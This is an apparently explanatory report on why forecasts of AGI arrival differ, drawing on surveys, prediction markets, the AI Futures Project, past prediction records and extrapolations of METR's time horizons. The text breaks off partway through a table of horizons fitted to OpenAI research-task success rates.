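The Cybernews survey is small too, but it shows that people can believe AGI is near or already here and also that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, though these beliefs are often treated as opposites. Of its 103 respondents, 68 said that AGI already exists or will within five years, and 54 said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 gave both answers. Presumably they think a breakthrough is coming soon or has already happened. In 2025, 76% of a panel run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That is an earlier view, and it did not amount to a prediction that AGI was far away.

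### Platforms and markets

Metaculus combines people's forecasts of when an AI system will pass a list of tests. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a system to pass a handful of tests involving text, school mathematics and a video game. Its other question adds harder tests, such as assembling a complicated model car. The four years between the two dates therefore come from the difference in tests and don't show that forecasters disagree. Neither list fits the common meaning of AGI very well. An AI that did most office work might fail the harder tests because it couldn't control a robot arm, and a system could pass the easier ones and still be useless in most jobs.

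People bet money on prediction markets, which should reward accuracy, but the reward is weak when the event is far away. Suppose a contract costs 45 cents and pays a dollar if AGI arrives by the end of 2040. A trader who thinks the true chance is 60% expects a profit of one third, or about 2% a year over 14 years. A government bond would probably pay more, so she doesn't buy the contract, and its price stays too low.

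A trader who thinks AGI might kill her, or make money worthless, has even less reason to bet on it. Metaculus forecasters don't bet, so they have no money tied up, but they may still wait decades to find out whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues reported that in early 2026 the central estimates from prediction markets, and from models based on trends in computing power, fell in the 2030s. The market estimates are better evidence of what traders think than of whether they have good reasons.

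### A model and the judgement inside it

The AI Futures Project combines a mathematical model with its members' judgement. It roughly defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The November forecast is based largely on a METR report about Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

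They then estimated the date in several ways. They got mid-2028 by extrapolating the growth in how much employees say AI speeds up their work, and late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the METR estimate, the median date was February 2027.

These methods aren't independent, because most start from METR's estimate or from what AI company staff report about themselves. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion. The miss is a reason both to expect AI sooner and to trust the model less.

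In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi shares much of the group's alarm but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a possibility.

The group's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If companies or governments did, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast would be untested. A forecast of what will happen has to include the chance of a slowdown, which makes the date later.

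### What company leaders stand to gain

The heads of AI companies generally give the earliest dates. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the FRI panel's forecasts fell far short of the companies' warnings about superintelligence. A chief executive who persuades people that AGI is close will find it easier to raise money, hire researchers and get the attention of governments. Leaders also tend not to give a probability or a definition, so it's hard to show later that they were wrong. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives OpenAI's target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but companies often miss their targets.

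These incentives are a reason to discount what the leaders say, but they don't show that it is false. The leaders know more than outsiders about unreleased models and what the next ones will cost. A financial interest also doesn't always lead people to predict early dates. Erdil co-founded a company that would profit from automation, yet he gives later dates than Kokotajlo.

Doubters who give no date are also hard to test. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that Marcus had called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Readers can't tell from that remark whether he would put AGI at 2035 or 2100.

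### Which dates moved in 2026

The Independent's article also said that the AI Futures Project had pushed its forecast for autonomous coding back from 2027 to the 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The figures came from the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published at the end of December. That model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

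By the time the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, its members' medians were later than 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that newspapers had compared an old most likely year with a new median. The two can be far apart. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives 2028 and 2029 12% each, and spreads the rest over later years, her most likely year is 2027. But her chances add up to only 44% by the end of 2029, so her median is 2030 or later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027 in January 2025, but he moved it to 2028 before *AI 2027* appeared, and by August 2025 it was about the end of 2029. His median therefore moved later by nearly two years after publication, while a reader of the headlines might have assumed seven.

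Others also moved their forecasts later during 2025. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, said many people had done so as they noticed how uneven AI's performance was, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of what an automated coder would need to be able to do. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the group's dates slightly earlier again. After the METR report in November, Lifland's median for a superhuman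 AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Three later updates have made the group's 2034 forecast for superintelligence out of date.

FRI can't say whether its panel's date for AGI has moved, because it hadn't asked for one before. It did repeat a question about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rose slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. AI Impacts' median for HLMI also became earlier, moving from 2047 to 2042. The 2042 median comes from answers researchers gave in December 2024, so it doesn't reflect their reaction to the AI of 2026.

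Erdil's views have changed a lot. In 2025 he expected AGI in 2045 or later and didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but he once gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040, in an undated interview with the Limitless Podcast.

### What remains when the milestones match

Some of the gap between forecasts comes from comparing different events. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median is 13 years later, in 2040, but it is for full automation, which people often take to include physical work. AI could surpass every human expert well before robots can do every job.

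Alexander thinks AI may be able to do most knowledge work years before it is widely used to do it. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only a 50% chance that it will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point.

In other cases, accounting for differences in definition widens the gap. HLMI covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, whereas FRI's AGI covers only non-physical work and may cost five times as much as people do. HLMI should generally be harder to reach, although FRI sets a high standard of quality. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI at 2042, while FRI's experts put AGI at 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. Part of the difference may come from FRI's requirements that the system be on sale and that a majority of the panel recognise it. The rest probably reflects who answered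 and how each organisation asked the question.

The conversation on Patel's podcast gives the most direct comparison, because Kokotajlo and Erdil were judging the same event with the same deadline. Patel confirms their reported odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which are above 50% for Kokotajlo and around 20% for Erdil. They used to be much further apart. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra. He expected to wait about three times as long as Cotra, and she expected to wait about three times as long as Kokotajlo. Both men now say that their probabilities aren't hugely different, and that either is high enough to require a serious plan.

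By the start of 2029 there will be some evidence about whether Erdil or Kokotajlo judged better, but not enough to settle it. Erdil gave an 80% chance that no intelligence explosion would happen by then, and Kokotajlo gave less than 50%. If none has happened, the evidence will favour Erdil by a factor of more than 1.6. If one has, it will favour Kokotajlo by a factor of more than 2.5. Someone who had trusted both equally would then lean towards one of them, but not overwhelmingly. In *AI #194*, Zvi expects some people to go much further and treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that everyone who took the possibility seriously was wrong.

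## How well have earlier predictions about AI done?

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. Believers and doubters have both made bad forecasts, and until recently few forecasts were precise enough to score.

### Early failures on both sides

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. By 1985, when Simon's twenty years were up, the AI that companies were buying was mostly "expert systems", collections of hand-written rules for narrow jobs such as checking computer orders.

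The early programs solved small problems and failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to check grew too fast. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 1,200 possible sequences of two moves and nearly three quadrillion of ten. The mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" central to a 1973 report for a British research council, and the government then withdrew most of its support for AI research. American military funding shrank too, and the field went through another boom and bust in the 1980s.

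Doubters' mistakes have usually been about particular tasks. In 1997, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. By 2010 Google's experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles, with people at the wheel in case something went wrong.

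The optimists and the doubters made different kinds of predictions, so their errors don't cancel out. The optimists predicted a machine that could do everything, while the doubters each named one task they thought machines wouldn't do for a long time. Machines learned to play chess and Go, and to make left turns when driving, without becoming generally intelligent.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

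The best-known study of such predictions as a group is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They used 257 statements about AI from 1950 to 2012, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each date to a single year and measured how far it was from the year the prediction was made.

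More than a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years away. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to interest people but far enough away that a forecaster may have retired before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die, and found no support for it.

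Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion was that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". In 2016 AI Impacts reported that their data did not record who was an expert. To compare experts with laypeople, they had misread a spreadsheet column about how each person had reached a prediction. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, but people still cite the conclusion, including Sarma and colleagues in their 2026 report for RAND.

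The collection also consists of public statements, and someone who expects AI soon has more reason to make one than someone who expects little for a century. The clustering may therefore partly reflect who speaks up. Surveys reduce this problem, and in AI Impacts' surveys the distance has shrunk. By Portfolio's figures, the median date for HLMI was 45 years ahead in 2016 and 18 years ahead in 2024. If researchers had simply been repeating that AI is a few decades away, the distance would have stayed the same. (It has now shrunk to within the suspicious range of 15 to 25 years, though.)

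### Scoring the forecasts of 2024 to 2026

Recent forecasts are easier to score because many give a number and a deadline. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He also sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so he was assessing his own forecasts as well as other people's.

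FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems from programming competitions. The time horizon here is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Annualised revenue is roughly a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Measure and deadline | Forecast | Outcome, from Todd |
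|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
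| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most, so the typical forecaster underestimated the results by more than he did. His only forecast that may have been too high was for the leading companies' revenue, with a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

He gives two explanations for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can grow. If a score doubles every six months, it rises from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who saw it go from 2% to 4% and expected two more points every six months would forecast 10%.

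The time-horizon figures match the original survey less closely. The Forecasting Research Institute published median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, so a result of exactly three hours would have reached only the public's median. METR added Anthropic's Mythos, the model in question, to its chart on 8 May, so Todd's "April" may refer to the model's release. The forecasts were still much too low. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the panel expected it to slightly more than double by the end of the year. By Todd's figure, it had doubled before the survey closed.

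In this survey, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts did. They expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks at 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. So Todd's claim that superforecasters underestimated progress most isn't true of this survey.

According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which the contributing mathematicians learned only later. Epoch AI, which runs the test, released a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so older and newer scores aren't strictly comparable. But even if nobody could have scored on any of the flawed problems, a forecast of 32% on the old version would correspond to only about 55% on the new one (0.32 / 0.58).

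The revenue figures are consistent with press reports. In August 2026 Reuters cited a source saying that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. But these numbers come from leaks and company statements, not audited accounts.

### The mathematics of 2026

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054.

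On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing liquids always have smooth solutions. The work reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

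If the proof is correct, it came 21 months after the survey instead of 29 years. A median of 2054 doesn't rule out such an early success, but it usually implies that one is unlikely. For a forecaster who thinks the chance is the same every year, the probability of success within 21 months (1.75 years) is

1 − 2^(−1.75/29) ≈ 4%

Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, did predict something like this in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

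Mathematicians haven't yet confirmed the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd says formal validation could take several years. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on AI and mathematical discovery, still listed the result as "to be confirmed" in November. OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts on 6 October, including work on three other Millennium problems, though such work may fall well short of a solution. The Next Web reported, for example, that the result on the Hodge conjecture covers one special class of objects. It also reported OpenAI's warning that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that many of the claimed results are correct but doubts that they show AI can invent new concepts, which he thinks matters more in mathematics than proving theorems.

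Someone also has to check that a result is new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of these questions, problem 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

There is evidence beyond Navier–Stokes that AI can help solve open problems. FrontierMath includes a separate list of 49 problems that nobody had solved. By autumn 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, AI had solved five by itself and people working with AI had solved another five. One of the ten was in "breakthrough", the hardest of the list's four classes. Ten out of 49 is about 20%, far below the scores of over 90% on problems with known answers. Part of that gap is to be expected, because mathematicians had already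 tried the open problems and failed. But a median forecast of 2054 now looks much too late, even if the Navier–Stokes proof turns out to be wrong.

### How *AI 2027* is doing

In February 2026, according to Observer, members of the AI Futures Project estimated that progress towards AGI was at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. Todd, citing the group's August update, puts the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's and considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

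At two-thirds of the scenario's pace, an event it places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would take 48 months and happen in April 2029. At 70–90% of the pace, it would happen between about March 2028 and January 2029. This arithmetic assumes a constant pace, but the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027 as AI takes over AI research. The group has so far graded only the slower and less surprising part of the scenario. A good score on that part is weak evidence about the rest, since many people who reject the ending also expected better coding agents in 2026.

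AI companies earned more than the group's scenario projected, but progress towards AGI was slower. The group's own median dates had also implied slower progress than in the scenario.

### What company leaders predicted

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned online scorecard, had settled five prominent predictions by mid-August and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth prediction, that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true in 2025.

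Musk's prediction missed, but some of the others came close. Amodei's forecast was wrong for software as a whole but only premature for his own company. Observer reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later gave a lower figure, over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. The agents Altman predicted did real work in coding and research in 2025, but the shopping and browsing agents sold to consumers mostly disappointed.

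Todd found that company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predict will happen in six months will take six to 18 months. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said AI was six to 12 months away from handling most software engineering from start to finish, so the rule will soon be tested again.

Todd's review and the Ledger give such different impressions largely because they score different kinds of predictions. Todd looked mostly at test results and revenue, while the Ledger selects the loudest claims, many of them about jobs or about AI surpassing people in general.

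### Better machines in a similar economy

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the political commentator Richard Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first prediction was clearly right, which makes him more puzzled that growth and employment have changed so little.

Most forecasters, including Todd in 2025, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in $100 billion a year by July, but that is about a third of 1% of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, so their revenue could beat every forecast without showing up in national statistics.

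The best-known case of someone confusing the two predictions involves radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that within five years computers would read scans better than radiologists, who would no longer be needed. He was partly right about the technology. By his count, about a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval in the United States. But he was wrong about the job, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation. When AI made reading a scan cheaper, he says, hospitals ordered more scans. He had also based his idea of the profession on a former student who disliked people and only read scans, while most radiologists do much more.

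There are some signs of disruption in figures narrower than national totals. Observer argues that *AI 2027* paid too little attention to damage already under way, citing an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent American graduates in late 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. Employers may have hired fewer graduates for other reasons, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap AI caused.

The success of the cautious economic forecasts is also less impressive than it looks, because national output and employment rarely change much in 18 months. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy in 2032 would have made the same forecast for 2026 as someone who expected it never to do so.

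### What a good record shows about AGI

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. AGI is a single event that has never occurred, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. Sarma and colleagues add that a person can be well calibrated on short, precise questions but badly calibrated on long, vague ones.

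Some reviews of past forecasts score them against current opinion rather than against what happened. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made several guesses at the computing power needed to train an AGI, one of them based on the human brain. She then calculated when AI companies would have that much, and her central date fell in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits her report with foreseeing the AI boom but says its date was about twenty years too late, judging by what other forecasters now expect. If AGI arrives in 2053, Cotra's original date will have been right. Marcus makes a similar mistake in the other direction when he calls projections of imminent AGI "widely off the mark" in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. This is true of Musk's prediction for 2025, but many of the projections give dates that haven't passed yet.

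Short-term questions can still test the steps that an AGI forecast relies on. A long stall in 2025 or 2026 would have been evidence against a forecast of AGI by 2030 that assumes current methods will keep producing better models. No stall came, so people who expected one should now give more weight to early dates. How much more depends on what they think AI still lacks. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to learn a new job over several months learns little from a FrontierMath score, because every problem in that test is well defined and has a known answer.

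The misses that Todd found among forecasters are also closer to one mistake than to three. The same new models raised the scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and lengthened the time horizons, so a forecaster who misjudged the trend after 2024 was likely to get all three wrong. Todd's review also gives only limited help in deciding whether to trust AI researchers or superforecasters. AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters know how to forecast, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one group over the other. The experts did better in Todd's review, but it covers a single period of unusually fast progress, and the more cautious group would have done better in a slowdown.

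The sceptics' long record of correct predictions has the same limitation. Someone who predicted every year since 1965 that AGI wouldn't arrive within twelve months would have been right about 60 times in a row, and would have the same record whether AGI was now two years away or two hundred.

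## How can the same measurements of progress yield such different dates?

According to Sarma and colleagues, people with the same employer, training and data often still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. The data they argue about most are METR's time horizons, which measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. The AI Futures Project considers METR's results the best benchmark for projecting progress towards very capable AI, but Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks they show almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

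### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which range from seconds of work to more than 20 hours. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and software checks most of the results. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline. The curve has roughly this form:

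p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p is the AI's chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

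*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's method, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) revised its task set, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the revision shortened the estimate for the years since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 from 109 days to 89, mostly because of the new tasks. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the estimated growth between them faster.

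### From 16 hours to a working year

In spring 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR said its tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the model could do nearly all of them. Any extrapolation from that figure therefore starts from an uncertain value.

If the 16-hour horizon was right, it has to grow 125-fold before AI can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is about seven doublings (2^7 = 128), which would take 1.7 years at 89 days each, 2.3 years at four months each, or 3.8 years at 196 days each. The table starts from a four-month doubling time and changes one assumption at a time.

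| Assumption changed | Doublings needed | Years from April 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 50% success, 2,000-hour task, steady four-month doubling | 7 | 2.3 | August 2028 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 7 | 1.7 | End of 2027 |
| Doubling every 196 days | 7 | 3.8 | Early 2030 |
| 80% success | 9.3 | 3.1 | May 2029 |
| A task of ten working years | 10.3 | 3.4 | September 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 7 | 1.7 | End of 2027 |
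| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 7 | 3.2 | Mid-2029 |
| Each doubling takes 50% more time | 7 | 10.7 | End of 2036 |
| The horizon levels off at 1,000 hours | – | – | Never |

The 80% row relies on the 2025 paper, which found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Someone who combines the three cautious choices, 80% success, a ten-year task and a 196-day doubling time, still gets a date of early 2033. Different doubling times therefore change the date by a few years. A forecaster who predicts a mid-century date has to doubt that the trend will continue, or that METR's tasks resemble the work that matters.

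Reliability alone doesn't add decades either, as long as the trend holds. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is no evidence of dependable performance and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR agrees that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately, since that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The formula gives a rough estimate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, then the 95% horizon is about a thirtieth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a two-hundredth. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than five minutes. That is a severe limitation, but at four months per doubling, the 99% horizon would reach 16 hours in about two and a half years. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at lower reliability,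 but hasn't been able to check.

The steady extrapolation has done well so far. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. About a month later, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which gives results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A four-month doubling from 16 hours in April would have given 38 hours by September, when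 OpenAI released Astra. The match is encouraging for people who trust the trend, although it compares results from different sets of tasks.

### Curves that bend later

An exponential is the simplest curve through METR's results, but people have reasons to expect faster or slower growth. Growth might be faster because a worker who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. AI might also speed up its own development, and Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's report on Anthropic suggests this is already happening. But when METR compared curves in 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a fixed date.

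It might also flatten. Many kinds of growth follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If K is the ceiling, H is the horizon and r is the initial growth rate, then the horizon grows at the rate

r × (1 − H / K)

While H is much smaller than K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential. When the horizon reached 16 hours, an S-curve with a ceiling of 160 hours would be only 10% below the exponential, and one with a ceiling of 1,600 hours would be 1% below. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to reveal such differences. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Yet AI would never get beyond a month's work on the lower S-curve, and would never reach a 2,000-hour task on either.

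METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny changes in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. The data so far rule out only a ceiling close to what AI can already do.

Forecasters therefore look beyond the graph for reasons to expect the trend to continue or change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that the fast growth since 2024 will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been putting a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. They could increase the amount quickly while it was a small share of the total, but once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. The post's median forecast is still three years to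 AGI. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

Money may run out too. Hastings-Woodhouse reports in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that, according to an Epoch AI estimate, a company could by 2030 train a model with 10,000 times the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. Another increase on that scale might cost more than the American economy could bear. Many people therefore think that AGI will either come by about 2030 or take much longer. Suppose, for example, that the horizon keeps doubling every four months until April 2027, when it reaches 128 hours, and then doubles only every three years. AI would reach a 2,000-hour task in 2039, rather than in August 2028 as it would if the four-month doubling continued. The two forecasts would be identical until April 2027.

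### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The person or AI doing one gets complete instructions, works alone, can usually make mistakes without serious consequences, and produces something that software can mark. METR found that AI did worse on "messier" tasks, and that its scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of using automatic tests.

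Witkin also considers METR's sample of human workers too small and too biased to support its conclusions. The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, which matter most for AGI. By January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the other times. Marcus's more basic objection, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is that human working time is a strange measure of difficulty for a machine. People took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write one payment-processing program, but that may be easier for a model than counting the letters in a word, which a child can do in seconds.

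Some of these flaws affect the dates less than their size suggests. METR thinks its task times are too long because the people it hired didn't know the projects, and an employee who did would finish sooner. If every time is ten times too long, the true horizon is ten times shorter, and AI needs an extra 3.3 doublings, a one-time delay of 13 months at the four-month pace. But if the error grows as tasks get longer, the delay could be decades, and five timed tasks are too few to rule that out.

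METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and on-screen computer use. It found similar exponential trends at different levels, though the data for many of these domains were less reliable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months, each factor of ten would again add about a year. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) concluded that METR's original study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

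Work that requires judgement may be a separate problem. METR's November update included tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved AI most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer at once. It is harder to use when nobody can tell for months whether a decision, such as which research direction to pursue, was right.

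METR also gave six AI models a research problem with no fixed answer, which was to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made this training more than 20 times faster. METR's very uncertain estimate is that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The AI models could spend up to $10,000 on each attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that even the best model was better value than a person only on budgets up to about $3,300. Newer models may do better, but these results are much less impressive than a horizon of 16 hours or more would suggest.

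### Two dates from four percentages

The closest thing to a measurement of real work comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks for its own staff without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

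Fitting METR's formula to these four percentages gives the horizons in the table, which also shows when the horizon would reach 2,000 hours if each trend continued. The fit treats the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | 2,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
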